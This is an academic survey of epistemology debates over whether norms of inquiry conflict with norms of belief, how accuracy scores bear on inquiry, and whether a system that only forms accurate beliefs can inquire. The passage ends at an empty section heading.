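Haziza also proposes that someone with excellent evidence for a proposition ought to judge it true if they take an attitude to it. This requirement does not oblige anyone to believe two things at once or to accumulate trivial beliefs. If the coat catches Ines's eye and she cannot help believing that it is green, she has not broken ZIP, because nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

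The solution works only if the permission stays conditional. Suppose Ines begins to think about the coat when she could easily stop. If this gave her unqualified permission to judge that it is green, the contradiction would return, because she still ought to be counting. Haziza has to say that the norm specifies the right attitude without permitting her to take one. Similarly, a rule that anyone who smokes must use the ashtray doesn't permit anyone to smoke.

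Haziza also denies that a belief is impermissible whenever forming it was impermissible. Suppose students may not use their phones during an exam, and one of them takes a picture of himself with his phone. He broke a rule by taking the picture, but he may keep it. Similarly, Ines should not have been thinking about the coat, but she has no reason to give up her belief. If she considers the matter again that evening, when the count is finished and her evidence is the same, she should still believe that the coat was green.

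This is a good answer to Friedman's worry about beliefs that people are permitted to have but not to acquire. A belief formed by wishful thinking remains defective because wishful thinking doesn't support it, whereas Ines's lapse doesn't weaken her evidence.

### Rational beliefs from irrational inquiries

Thorstad reaches a similar verdict by arguing that norms of belief and norms of inquiry concern different questions, and he finds the same division in practical life. Mudge sees a child drowning, tosses a coin to decide whether to help, gets heads and sets out to save the child. She has the intention she ought to have, but she ought not to have reached it by tossing a coin. Conversely, a lifeguard with a dozen swimmers in trouble may be right to head for the nearest without comparing them, even if she could see that another needed her more. We can praise her method and criticise the resulting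 intention without contradiction.

On this view, Ines would be inquiring irrationally if she attended to the coat, but her belief about it would be rational. Thorstad calls this a tension that philosophers should learn to live with. He thinks evidentialists, who hold that rational beliefs are those that fit the evidence, never meant to say how people should spend their time. Richard Feldman, a leading evidentialist, wrote that evidentialism is about rationality at a given time, not about how to conduct inquiry over time.

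Thorstad therefore agrees with Friedman about more than he seems to. He considers a norm permitting people to start any inquiry that leads to a well-supported belief, and rejects it where it conflicts with ZIP. He and Friedman both deny that Ines may stop counting to form the belief. They disagree about whether epistemologists were ever committed to saying she may.

Falbo objects that norms of inquiry can apply to beliefs too. Enzo, a scientist, gets depressed and cannot work when he thinks his colleagues dislike him. They do dislike him, and he has overwhelming evidence of it. Through wishful thinking he comes to believe that everyone finds him the friendliest person in the laboratory, and his research flourishes. If norms of inquiry favor beliefs that help people answer their questions, they favor Enzo's belief, which violates norms of belief. Both sets of norms now apply to the same belief,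 so separating beliefs from inquiries no longer removes the conflict.

Thorstad says of a similar case, about the head of a laboratory, that causing oneself to have such a belief may be a rational way to inquire even though the belief is irrational. This reply seems right. ZIP is a norm about taking means, and Enzo can take a means to his discoveries by getting himself to believe something. That doesn't make the belief rational, just as a pill that made him believe it would not be evidence for it. The case is harder for Friedman, because if every epistemic norm is a norm of inquiry, she needs one that Enzo's belief violates even though the belief serves his inquiries.

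In *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, Cao suggests dividing the norms of belief into those that guide inquiry and those used to evaluate beliefs. Cao agrees with Friedman that the first kind need substantial revision. On this proposal, the guiding norms could forbid Ines to form the belief, but the belief could still be good by the evaluative norms.

### Two arguments that the duty is practical

Falbo's own solution is that norms of inquiry are practical. Someone who wants to cook a fine dinner has a reason to go shopping, but no one thinks there are therefore special gastronomic norms for shopping. Likewise, the norms on Ines's counting aren't epistemic just because she wants knowledge. Conflicts between practical and epistemic norms are familiar. In an example from Robert Nozick, the evidence in court shows that a mother's son has committed a grave crime, but believing it would make her miserable.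 If Ines's case is a conflict of this kind, it doesn't make epistemology incoherent.

Falbo also uses an objection from Sophie Horowitz. People inquire better when they aren't hungry, so if every means to knowledge came under an epistemic norm, epistemic norms would sometimes call for eating a sandwich. Friedman could limit epistemic norms to acts of gathering, attending to and weighing evidence. That would include counting and exclude eating, but she would have to explain why the limit falls there. ZIP as she states it has no such limit, so if Ines will faint before she finishes unless she eats, eating is a necessary means.

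Friedman's reply to the general point is that a norm can be about means and ends and still be epistemic. Some philosophers think that even norms of belief exist because people want truth or knowledge and following the evidence is a means to it, but they still consider those norms epistemic. But the reply only shows that ZIP might be epistemic, and anyone who rejects that account of norms of belief can reject the comparison.

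Flamini begins with a different objection, that ZIP is false. Wanting to know something cannot by itself create a duty to find out. Someone planning to murder a business partner may want to know how to hide the body, but it is not true that they ought to take the necessary means to finding out. Friedman avoids such cases by considering only inquirers with good reasons. Flamini thinks the principle should then include those reasons. He proposes that if someone has a reason to figure out an answer, they have a reason to take means to it, and the strength of the second reason depends on the strength of the first.

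The conflict returns when the original reason is decisive. If someone has given a niece sesame seeds and then realises that she might be allergic to them, they have a duty to find out. They must not let other facts distract them, however good their evidence for those facts. Flamini argues that such duties are always practical. Someone who doesn't know the recipe for carbonara has some epistemic reason to look it up, since knowledge is better than ignorance, but they have no duty to do so. A new chef at a restaurant that specialises in carbonara does have that duty, and the job fully explains it. Similarly, Ines has a duty to count because her employer needs the number.

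These examples don't quite show that epistemic reasons never contribute to a duty, because in each one the practical reason is enough by itself. A test would need a case where the practical reason alone falls slightly short, such as a historian who has only a mild professional interest in a document that could transform our understanding of a whole period. Flamini also leaves open whether epistemic and practical reasons can combine to create a duty *not* to inquire, for example when someone already knows an answer and has a more important question to settle. Such a duty would be partly epistemic and would resemble the prohibition that Friedman derives from ZIP.

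Thorstad's position lies between these views. In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, he counts a norm as epistemic if it derives from the value of things such as truth, knowledge and understanding. Some duties to gather evidence qualify. ZIP is at most partly epistemic, because its force also comes from what the inquirer wants to know, and clutter avoidance is not epistemic at all, because it depends only on the person's interests. He has since moved further towards the practical view. A response in the Syndicate symposium describes his book as arguing that inquiry is practical decision-making, not an epistemic activity with its own aims and norms.

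### Norms that belong to inquiry alone

Norms of inquiry might be neither practical norms nor an extension of norms of belief. One reason is that the value of accurate beliefs does not seem to explain what Ines ought to do. She might gain hundreds of accurate beliefs by spending the hour watching the crowd, while counting gives her one that matters. If the aim were simply to have more accurate beliefs, she should watch the crowd. Her question explains why counting is progress and watching the crowd is a distraction, so norms of inquiry seem to depend on questions in a way that norms of belief do not. Showing that they aren't practical norms would take a further argument, since Ines's job also explains why the number matters.

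Christoph Kelp offers such an argument, which Falbo discusses. Inquiring always involves trying to learn something, whereas a person can go shopping without wanting to cook. Kelp compares inquiry with chess, which has a built-in aim and its own norms. He holds that the built-in aim of inquiry is knowledge, which makes inquiry a separate source of norms. This view also suggests an answer to the problem about sandwiches, since the rules of chess don't require a hungry player to eat.

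Falbo replies that baseball and Pokémon card games have built-in aims too, and that it would be extravagant to recognise a separate kind of normativity for each. Inquiry also differs from chess in that nobody designed it. And some rules about learning do concern food, such as those for school meals in the United States. Flamini adds that nobody seems to be required to answer a question simply because it is a question. People have reason to answer questions because they need the answers for something or because knowing is better than not knowing.

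Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen would unite the norms differently, by deriving reasons for belief from reasons to find things out. Believing the true answer is part of figuring it out, so a reason to figure it out is also a reason to have that belief. Ines would have a weak reason to form a belief about the coat and a strong reason to go on counting, and she could weigh one against the other. Flamini, who sets out this view in detail, objects that its underlying principle gives people too many reasons, because it supports any act that has some chance of helping. Another difficulty is that if Ines had no reason to find out the colour of the coat, she would have no epistemic reason to believe that it was green, even while looking at it.

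### A choice for Friedman's readers

In *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, Domínguez reads Friedman's proposal as a dilemma. Philosophers must either accept that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry are the same, and so revise the norms of belief, or reject that revision and explain why Friedman's reasons for uniting the norms fail. Domínguez takes the second option.

Domínguez finds two arguments in Friedman's paper. The first is that ZIP contradicts the permissions to believe on good evidence. The second, which doesn't depend on a contradiction, is that a norm is epistemic only if it helps people settle their questions correctly, and a blanket permission to believe on good evidence covers many beliefs that settle nothing anyone is asking. When Ines sits on a bench with nothing to find out, the contradiction does not arise, but under the second argument she still has no blanket permission to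 believe that a passer-by's coat is green.

Domínguez shows how far the revision would reach by comparing two people who want to see a film. Erika, out for a walk, checks a reliable website on her phone and learns that the film is showing at eight. Eric, an estate agent, reads the same page and forms the same belief, but he has only five minutes left to check a property before two buyers arrive, and he runs out of time to check the bathroom. If ZIP is an epistemic norm, Eric's judgment about the film was epistemically impermissible and Erika's was permissible, even though they had the same evidence. They differed only in which question was more pressing. Domínguez argues that this is usually a practical matter, so what people may believe would then depend on their jobs and appointments.

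This goes further than the claim that Hannah needs better evidence about her bank's opening hours when her mortgage is at stake. Her stakes come from acting on the belief. Little depends on whether Eric is right about the film, and no amount of extra evidence would make his judgment permissible. Friedman would say that which questions a person has open is an epistemic matter, even if practical needs determine their order. But practical needs would still indirectly influence which judgments are permissible.

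In another of Domínguez's cases, Marcus sits on a bench when he should be working on a school assignment due the next day. He watches a man run down the street and into number 12. Two police officers arrive, looking for a pickpocket, and Marcus tells them where the man went. If ZIP is an epistemic norm, Marcus was not permitted to form the belief that the man went into number 12. But the officers may believe it because he says so, and it would be absurd for them to ask whether he had homework.

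Friedman could answthat the officers rely on Marcus's knowledge, which he has even if he should have spent his evening differently. A photograph taken against the rules can still be good evidence. But she would then have to accept Haziza's point that an impermissible act can lead to a good belief, and she would have less reason to call Marcus's failing epistemic.

Domínguez concludes that ZIP is not an epistemic norm and that the two sets of norms are therefore distinct. Haziza's view shows that one can reject the unity of the norms and still count ZIP as epistemic, as long as some other epistemic norms do not derive from inquiry.

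### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate thinks Ines should stop counting to look at the coat, or denies that she would know its colour if she looked. They disagree partly about what the traditional norms of belief mean. Friedman takes them to permit people to form a belief at a given moment, and forming it takes up some of that moment. If the norms specify only which attitude fits the evidence, as Haziza and Thorstad think, they never conflicted with ZIP. The window case is then an objection to careless wording of the norms, which epistemologists can correct without giving up much.

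Whether to call ZIP "epistemic" is partly a choice of words. Falbo classifies norms by the kind of thing they govern and Friedman by what they help people achieve, and both can describe Ines's hour accurately. But it is a substantive question whether a fault in forming a belief carries over to the belief, and Haziza's exam photograph counts against the view that it does. It is also a substantive question whether two people with the same evidence can differ in what they are epistemically permitted to judge because they are asking different questions, and the case of Eric and Erika counts against the view that they can.

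If Friedman is right, an assessor would need to know what a reasoning system was trying to find out in order to tell whether its judgments were epistemically permissible. If her critics are right, the assessor could check each belief against the evidence and consider separately whether the system had spent its time on the right questions.

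## Whether the value of accurate belief explains inquiry

Even if norms of belief and norms of inquiry are distinct, the value of accurate belief might explain both. Following the evidence tends to give people accurate beliefs, and investigating tends to make their beliefs more accurate. If this explanation were complete, a theory of accurate belief would already include a theory of inquiry. Philosophers who measure accuracy numerically have worked out this idea in enough detail for others to test it.

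### Scoring a credence

The most common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Ines has a credence of 0.7 that the book is on the shelf. Her penalty is 0.09 if it is there and 0.49 if it isn't. The total penalty for several credences is the sum of their individual penalties.

Ben has a fair coin under his hand and a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads. His penalty is 0.25 whichever way it landed. A friend who glimpsed the coin offers to tell him the result, and such reports are right 80 percent of the time, for heads and tails alike. If the friend says heads, Ben's credence in heads should rise to 0.8, and if the friend says tails, it should fall to 0.2. In both cases there is an 80 percent chance that his penalty will be 0.04 and a 20 percent chance that it will be 0.64. Asking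 could therefore increase his penalty, but it reduces his expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

This holds for more than coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a general result that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Anyone who thinks a free test might change their credences should expect it to make those credences more accurate, as measured by the Brier score and others like it. Real tests take time, effort or money, and the result doesn't show whether the gain in accuracy is worth it.

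### Turning down the test

Suppose Ben tells his friend not to bother. To see whether he has broken a norm of belief, let *p* be the credence that his evidence supports and *x* the credence he has. His expected penalty has two parts:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The second part, (x − p)², is the penalty for having a credence that does not fit the evidence, and it is zero when x = p. The first part is the penalty for having inconclusive evidence, and Ben cannot reduce it by choosing a different credence. If he were 90 percent confident of heads for no reason, his expected penalty would be 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. With his actual credence, his expected penalty is 0.25. His friend's report would lower the first part from 0.25 to 0.16, but the second part is already zero, so Ben breaks no rule about fitting his credence to his evidence when he refuses the report.

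Ben doesn't break any other epistemic rule either, if Kelly is right that such rules don't cover gathering evidence. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* describes this view. Anyone who thinks Ben was lazy may want to appeal to the score, since 0.16 is better than 0.25.

But a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to bring about the better ones. Veritism is the view that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* presents veritism as explaining epistemic norms when combined with consequentialism, the view that people ought to do what promotes the good. One can accept veritism and reject consequentialism. Kurt Sylvan, for instance, holds that the right response to the value of accuracy is to respect it, not to promote it. People who respect promises keep the ones they make, but they don't make extra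 promises just to keep them. Ben may respect accuracy in the same way by not being more confident than his evidence allows.

The score also leaves open how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who is paid for a forecast according to a scoring rule and can first flip a coin repeatedly to learn more about it, at a cost per flip. Under every "proper" scoring rule, experts maximize their expected payment by reporting what they really think, but the rules differ in how many flips they encourage. If the Brier penalty were doubled, for example, Ben's best credence would still be 0.5, but his expected gain from asking would rise from 0.09 to 0.18. If the effort of asking counted as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, asking would be worthwhile only under the doubled penalty. The expert flips the coin because of the payment, whereas a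 belief-only system could correctly conclude that a test would lower its expected penalty and still not run it.

### More true beliefs about sand

Ines would have gained more accurate beliefs by watching the crowd than by counting windows, and the same problem arises for whole research projects. If all true beliefs count equally, Ben should probably spend a year counting the grains of sand in a thousand jars rather than looking for a cure for a disease, because the search may give him very few true beliefs. Even if medical discoveries imply many further truths, Ben could gain a greater number of true beliefs by counting the grains in more jars.

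Pérez Carballo (2018), in *Good Questions*, starts from a similar contrast between having a true botanical theory and knowing how many plants there are in North Dakota. The theory seems more valuable, even apart from its practical uses. To explain this, Pérez Carballo first ranks questions by how much more accurate one should expect to become by learning their answers. Suppose someone will toss a coin three times, and the coin is either fair or biased to land tails 80 percent of the time. If one's credence that it is biased is 0.5, learning whether it is biased improves one's expected Brier score by 0.11, and learning how the first toss will land improves it by 0.086. If that credence is 0.8, the first toss is the better question, with an expected improvement of 0.108, compared with 0.07 for learning whether the coin is biased.

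Accuracy can therefore favour one question over another, but in some cases it does not distinguish between questions that seem very different in value. Suppose a coin lands heads on four of five tosses. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the coin was fair or that it had an 80 percent chance of landing heads should now have a credence of about 0.7 that it is biased. Suppose they also have the same credence that the coin is five days old. The expected gain in accuracy is the same for both questions, but only the coin's bias would help to explain the four heads.

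Pérez Carballo's solution is to give extra weight to accuracy about propositions that help explain whatever one wants to explain. (The paper's formula gives errors about those propositions a smaller multiplier when they need a larger one, but this is easy to correct.) Any fixed positive weight leaves Ben's best credence unchanged, because multiplying both parts of his expected penalty by the same number doesn't change which credence minimizes it. Weights can therefore guide inquiry without distorting belief. For the same reason, someone could fit every credence perfectly to the evidence and still have no idea which weights to use. Pérez Carballo takes them from a goal of explaining something in particular.

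The weights must also not depend on the answer. Suppose that accuracy about whether a patient has a disease matters three times as much if the patient has it. A doctor whose evidence supports a credence of 0.5 would then minimise the expected penalty with a credence of 0.75. Ben Levinstein showed that scores of this kind no longer favour the credence that fits the evidence. He also argues that importance often does depend on the answer. If he is right, people who try to do well on a score that reflects what matters to them can end up with credences that don't fit their evidence.

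A veritist may answer that inquirers want to understand things, and that understanding is valuable because truth is. *Understanding and veritism* (2024) defends a position of this sort, on which truth is the fundamental epistemic good even if the proper goal of inquiry is understanding. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why someone studies plants rather than sand, which is just as good a source of truths. People take up botany because they want to understand plants.

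### Gluing the coin

The value of accuracy does not determine which questions people should pursue, and Carr (2025) argues in *Interventions in inquiry* that it also does not determine how they should pursue the questions they choose. Carr rejects *zetetic veritism*, the view that one act is better for inquiry than another if it leads to greater expected accuracy, and that an act is permissible only if no available act would do better. An act's expected accuracy is the average accuracy of one's later credences across the ways the world might be, weighted by how likely each is *if one performs the act*. An act can therefore have high expected accuracy because it fits one's credences to the world or because it changes the world.

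Suppose a coin is lying in a tray that a machine will shake tonight, and Ben wants to know which side will be up in the morning. If he does nothing, his expected penalty for inaccuracy is 0.25. He can study the machine's settings and make a prediction that is 80 percent reliable, which lowers the penalty to 0.16. Or he can glue the coin to the tray, heads up, which lowers it to almost zero. Zetetic veritism requires him to use the glue, even though he would then have an accurate belief about the coin without having found anything out.

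In Carr's main example, a biologist discovers a small, isolated ecosystem whose plants and fungi will change in unpredictable ways. The biologist could observe it and remain uncertain about much of its future, or burn it down and predict its future almost perfectly. Carr's other examples are less destructive. Someone who wants to know the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn can watch a series of draws or pour in blue dye. Someone who wonders where a flock of birds will be next January can follow reports of sightings or build a sanctuary comfortable enough to ensure that they come. Zetetic veritism requires the second option in each case, and Carr objects that the norms of inquiry surely don't require it.

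Defenders of zetetic veritism can object that ash is disorderly, so there may be more to get wrong about it than about living plants. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, an earlier draft of Carr's paper, answers by letting the biologist turn the ecosystem into a diamond and bury it in lead-lined concrete. A better objection is that burning the ecosystem destroys the chance to learn how it would have developed, or to discover general laws of biology. Carr replies that the example can be adjusted so that the ecosystem is too complex for observation to reveal much about how it develops, and biologists could learn the same laws from many others like it. Burning this one might then do little harm to science, but it would still be strange if inquiry *required* it.

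Someone might say instead that luring birds isn't an act of inquiry, so the norms of inquiry don't apply to it. Carr doubts that acts of inquiry form a distinct class, since even eating a taco provides evidence that the salsa hasn't gone off. One could reply that an act belongs to an inquiry only if the person does it in order to answer a question. That rules out most taco eating but not building the sanctuary, since a person could build it in order to be certain where the birds will be in January. On Daniel Friedman's account, which explains inquiry by an intention to form a settled attitude to an answer, this person seems to be inquiring.

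Saying that inquiry aims at knowledge does not help either, because once the glue has dried, Ben knows that the coin will be heads up. Carr argues that people can gain true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and that only discovery is valuable for inquiry.

A belief can also make itself true directly. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery always equals her credence that she will recover. If her credence is *c*, her expected penalty for inaccuracy is c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore gives her a reason to be certain, but no reason to prefer being certain of recovery to being certain of death. Some veritists accept this, on the ground that nobody should turn down a true belief so easily obtained. The Scientist AI design is meant to keep a predictor from learning to make its beliefs true in this way. Under its requirement of consequence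 invariance, training never selects a predictor by the effects its answers have on the world, so training also cannot reward it for changing the facts.

### Facts that do not depend on the inquirer

Carr describes a possible alternative, *zetetic observationalism*. On this view, accuracy about a proposition contributes to the value of an inquiry only if the inquirer cannot change the chance that the proposition is true. Ben can affect which side of the coin will be up in the morning, so accuracy about that does not count. Accuracy about which side would be up *if he left the coin alone* can still count, because he cannot affect that, assuming that the machine's settings already determine it.

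| What Ben does tonight | Expected penalty on which side will be up | Expected penalty on which side would be up if he left the coin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Studies the machine | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Glues the coin heads up | About 0 | 0.25 |

Zetetic veritism uses the middle column, at least if that column's question is the one Ben is asking, and favours gluing the coin. Observationalism uses the last column and favours studying the machine. Ben already knew what would happen if he glued the coin, so he learns nothing by gluing it.

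Observationalism also explains why an intervention can be worse for inquiry than wasting time. A biologist who plays video games all afternoon learns nothing about an ecosystem but can still study it tomorrow, while one who burns the ecosystem destroys the evidence of how it would have developed.

A veritist could try to get the same results by saying that Ben's real question was about the machine. This is plausible for Ben, but less so for someone who wants to photograph the birds in January and only needs to know where they will be. According to Carr, one advantage of observationalism is that it does not depend on deciding what a person's real question is.

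### What observationalism costs

Carr neither endorses nor rejects observationalism, and acknowledges that it has surprising consequences, including that learning the answer to one's question often has no value for inquiry. Suppose Ines wonders whether the library book will still be on the shelf tomorrow. She could hide it among the atlases tonight, so she can affect the answer. If she leaves it alone and finds it on the shelf the next day, observationalism implies that learning this has no value for her inquiry, whereas learning that the book would be there if she did not interfere does. Carr suggests that this is tolerable because facts about what would happen without interference, taken together, can amount to an answer to the original question. Ines knows that she left the book alone, so learning that it would be there if she did gives her the answer.

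It is harder to accept that the value of what people learn depends on acts they would never perform. Suppose two people watch the same draws from the same urn, and one of them has a bottle of dye that she has no intention of using. Learning that the next ball is blue can have value for the person without the dye but not for her. As people gain more power over the world, fewer facts about its future are directly valuable to learn. They can still investigate how things would go without their intervention, so they do not run out of things to learn, but an unused bottle of dye still seems like the wrong sort of thing to affect the value of what someone learns.

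It also follows that the norms of belief and the norms of inquiry measure accuracy differently. If Ben has a credence of 0.7 that the coin will be heads up in the morning and 0.6 that it will be tails up, his credences are incoherent. Philosophers often explain what is wrong with such credences by showing that others would be more accurate whatever happened. But Ben can affect whether the coin is heads up or tails up, so this explanation would not work with a score that ignored propositions he can affect. The norms of belief must therefore use a score that includes every proposition, while the norms of inquiry use one that leaves many out.

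This undermines attempts to explain inquiry by the value of accurate belief. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* argues that something must explain why accuracy about only some propositions counts, and that the value of truth cannot, because the beliefs that don't count may be just as true. Perhaps people inquire to learn what the world is like apart from what they do to it. That aim is more specific than accuracy, and someone could have perfectly accurate beliefs without it.

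### When an experiment has to interfere

Scientists interfere with what they study all the time, so a useful view of inquiry has to allow for this. Observationalism allows most of it. A biologist who introduces a new species into an ecosystem changes the ecosystem, but she is asking what would happen if the species were there, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone introduces it. She also learns that the species has entered the ecosystem. On this view, learning that has no value for her inquiry, which seems right. Similarly, engineers who crash a car into a wall decide whether that car is wrecked, but not how a car of its design crumples at a given speed.

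Sometimes people cannot check a fact without risking changing it. In an example from the draft, someone wonders whether the person lying silently beside them is asleep, but every way of finding out risks waking that person. Observationalism handles this case well. Whether the other person was asleep a moment ago is already fixed, so the best test is the one that reveals most about that moment. Listening to their breathing is better than asking, "Are you awake?", even though any answer to the question would almost certainly be a true "yes".

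Quantum measurement is a harder case for observationalism. On the popular Copenhagen interpretation, a particle often has no definite position until someone measures it, and the measurement gives it one. A physicist who measures the position then seems to create a truth, much as Ben does with the glue. Before the measurement, there may be no fact about where the particle would be if the physicist measured it. Observationalism therefore cannot explain the measurement's value as the value of learning that particular result. But physicists usually measure many particles prepared in the same way to learn how likely each result is. Those probabilities do not depend on whether anyone takes the measurement, and each result is valuable as evidence about them. Once the measurement is over, nobody can control its result, so reading the dial can be an ordinary case of discovery.

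People can also ask about their own future acts, such as whether they will go to the gym tomorrow, even though the answer is up to them. Carr replies that such questions arise most naturally when people expect to be weak-willed and so do not see the act as under their present control. Once they start to deliberate, their question changes from what they will do to what they should do, and they cannot settle that just by going. This seems right about the gym, but deliberating does not always replace predicting. A doctor choosing between two treatments may also want to predict which one she will prescribe, so that the pharmacy can order enough of it. She controls the answer to her question, so observationalism gives an accurate answer no value for her inquiry, even though the pharmacy needs one.

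Even in the cases it handles best, observationalism does not determine which question to ask. The number of grains that were on a beach this morning is as independent of anyone's interventions as the laws of physics are. Carr offers independence only as a necessary condition for a fact to matter to inquiry, so the condition does not rule out counting sand instead of looking for a cure. Falbo, who thinks that mainly practical considerations settle whether to inquire, can favor looking for the cure because it is the only one of the two that people need.

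## Whether a system that only forms accurate beliefs can inquire

People look for a cure rather than count sand because they need the cure. A belief-only system needs nothing, and a short argument concludes that it does not inquire:

1. Whoever inquires into a question has an interrogative attitude towards it, such as curiosity or wondering.
2. Interrogative attitudes are goal-directed.
3. A belief-only system has no interrogative attitudes.
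4. So a belief-only system does not inquire.

Step 3 is true by definition, and the conclusion follows from steps 1 and 3 alone. If step 2 is true, any system that inquires has at least one goal, so nobody can make a belief-only system inquire without giving it a goal, even by adding only a little curiosity.

### Who accepts which step

Theories of inquiry divide over step 1, but most of those that reject it still imply that a belief-only system doesn't inquire.

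| Account of inquiry | Does inquiry require an interrogative attitude? | Does a belief-only system inquire? |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Friedman | Yes | No |
| Guilielmo | Yes, and it must guide action | No |
| Rosa | Yes, along with a desire or need to know | No |
| Daniel Friedman | No, but it requires an intention to answer | No, because it has no intentions |
| Falbo and Woodard | No, since people can seek to confirm what they know | No, unless it seeks to confirm or improve something |
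| Smith | No, only activity aimed at an answer | Perhaps, if the aim can come from someone else |
| Kelp | No, since automatic belief formation counts | Yes |

Daniel Friedman, Falbo and Woodard replace the interrogative attitude with something else that the system lacks. All three could accept a weaker version of step 1, on which an inquirer needs some state that moves them to answer a question, check its answer or understand it better. Kelp is the clearest exception, because he uses "inquiry" more widely, so that the system inquires whenever it forms a belief.

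Step 2 has wide support among theories of curiosity and wondering. Only Drucker clearly rejects it, holding that wondering has a function but the wonderer needs no goal, and Carruthers accepts it in a weak sense. Guilielmo quotes Jane Friedman as holding that every inquirer acts with some aim, but in *The Examined Life*, Friedman (2026) repeats her earlier conclusion that inquiring is not essentially a means to an end. People who do crosswords, for example, seldom care about the answers and enjoy working them out. But they would be annoyed if someone else filled in the grid, so they still prefer some outcomes to others and are goal-directed, even if knowing the answers is not their goal.

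### Two systems and one camera

Suppose a camera sweeps slowly along the shelves on the library's third floor, and two systems receive its images. They began with the same information and update perfectly on every image. Each has a credence of 0.7 that the book Ines needs is on the shelf. Each also correctly believes that pointing the camera at the end of aisle nine would settle the question, cutting its expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to about 0.01.

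One system, the recorder, does nothing about this. The other, the searcher, has the book's location on a list of open questions, so it turns the camera to aisle nine. The book is there, and both systems receive the image, so both credences rise to 0.99.

The two systems had the same evidence about the book and the same credences throughout. They therefore complied equally well with norms of belief, even though only the searcher looked for the book.

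The searcher differs from the recorder because an open question affects what it does next, not because it has the means to look. If someone gave the recorder control of the camera, it would still believe that a look at aisle nine would settle the matter, but it would not turn the camera. If a timer happened to stop the camera at aisle nine, both systems would learn where the book was, but neither would have looked for it. And if someone cut the searcher's cable, it could still go through old images for signs that a reader had returned the book.

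Friedman describes two people who each partly resemble the recorder. Chip has an implant that gives him the answer to any question as soon as he becomes curious about it. He is curious about many things and knows a great deal, but he never inquires, because his curiosity never leads him to do anything. X has taken a drug that removes all his interest in learning. He still has beliefs and desires, and he can walk to the shop for juice, but he doesn't look for cars when he crosses the road. Friedman remarks that he will not live long. The recorder is as indifferent as X but much better informed, because it keeps receiving images.

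Chip's case shows that curiosity is not enough for inquiry. X's case is supposed to show what someone without curiosity lacks, but Friedman has to stipulate that X doesn't have even a practical wish to know where the cars are. If X wanted to stay alive and acted on his belief that looking helps, he would look. So the case supports only the claim that an inquirer needs some interest in the answer. That is enough for Friedman, who uses "curiosity" broadly to include wanting an answer for the sake of something else.

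### When someone else asks

Suppose Ines types "Is the book on the shelf?" and the recorder outputs "0.7". One might say that the recorder has now inquired into a question that Ines supplied.

Friedman imagines a man called Bud, who wears a device that correctly answers every question he asks, and who asks it every question that occurs to him. She counts Bud as an inquirer because he asks questions, though only barely. Nothing in the story suggests that the device inquires. In another of her examples, a game-show contestant has to say how many jellybeans are in a vat, and may ask the man who filled it. The contestant inquires by asking the man, who just says what he knows.

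Still, people often inquire into questions that others have given them. If Ines asks a librarian about the book and the librarian goes upstairs to check, the librarian is inquiring too. What the recipient does in response to the question matters more than who thought of it. Friedman distinguishes two ways of putting a question to oneself: retrieving an answer one already has, and working out a new one from what one knows. The recorder has its credence of 0.7 ready and only has to report it. If it had no credence ready, and Ines's question determined which of a million stored images it went through, the question would guide a search for as long as the query lasted. The system would then arguably be inquiring, but it would no longer be a belief-only system.

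### Knowing which questions are open

The recorder may also have beliefs about questions. It may believe that nobody has established where the book is, that this matters to Ines, and that one look would settle it. These beliefs might seem to serve the same function as wondering.

Being uncertain doesn't require thinking about one's own knowledge. Critics of the desire-to-know account argued that small children and animals can be curious without such thoughts, and *Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa 2026) extends this point to uncertainty. Rosa concludes that having beliefs does not guarantee that a machine is uncertain about anything.

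Such beliefs are also not sufficient for inquiry, since the recorder has them and does nothing. A defender of the system could say that these beliefs make it irrational not to wonder. *Inquiring attitudes and erotetic logic* calls principles that specify when failing to wonder about a question is irrational "norms of expansion". But a recorder that breaks such a norm is still not wondering, even though it ought to.

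The reply has more force if, as some philosophers hold, beliefs about what one ought to do can move a thinker to act without a desire. A system that believed it ought to find the book might then start looking. But if that belief reliably led the system to choose acts that would locate the book, the belief would be goal-directed, and the system would have acquired a goal through it. Designers who wanted a system without goals would therefore need to check its beliefs about what it ought to do.

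### Belief as a closed question

Friedman argues that believing an answer to a question is a position in inquiry, that of treating the question as closed. If so, a system that only forms beliefs takes many such positions, but Friedman also says that people do not typically investigate or wonder about what they believe. A system with only credences would not have closed its questions, since on her view high confidence leaves them open.

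A more worrying version of the reply is that a state counts as belief partly because it settles questions. If so, a system that never had a question to settle could have no beliefs, so a belief-only system would be impossible. Friedman does not go this far, since X has beliefs and no questions. If someone else did, one could say that the recorder has states that fit the evidence as well as any belief could, and ask whether a system with only those states inquires. The camera example would still work.

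### Inquiring together

Ines could also work with the recorder, asking it where to look, turning the camera herself and reading off the new credence. It seems natural to say that they found the book together, and perhaps that the pair inquired.

Even if Ines and the recorder inquire together, it doesn't follow that each of them inquires. If Ines goes to lunch, the search stops. When two detectives share a case and one goes to lunch, the other carries on, because both want to know who did it. The recorder is more like an accurate instrument that Ines uses than a second detective.

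A machine without questions of its own can still have a large influence on which questions people ask and how they pursue them. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes a project to record the sets of questions that serious researchers agree one must face to have a view on some central question. An AI could use these sets to help people think the matter through for themselves. AI may also influence inquiry in less welcome ways. Monosov's *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) treats asking a question as a choice that involves weighing a quick reduction in uncertainty against effort, later benefits and the value of leaving the question open. Monosov suggests that people who get used to fast answers that take little effort may gradually come to prefer quick resolution to long investigations.

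### A state that starts and guides a search

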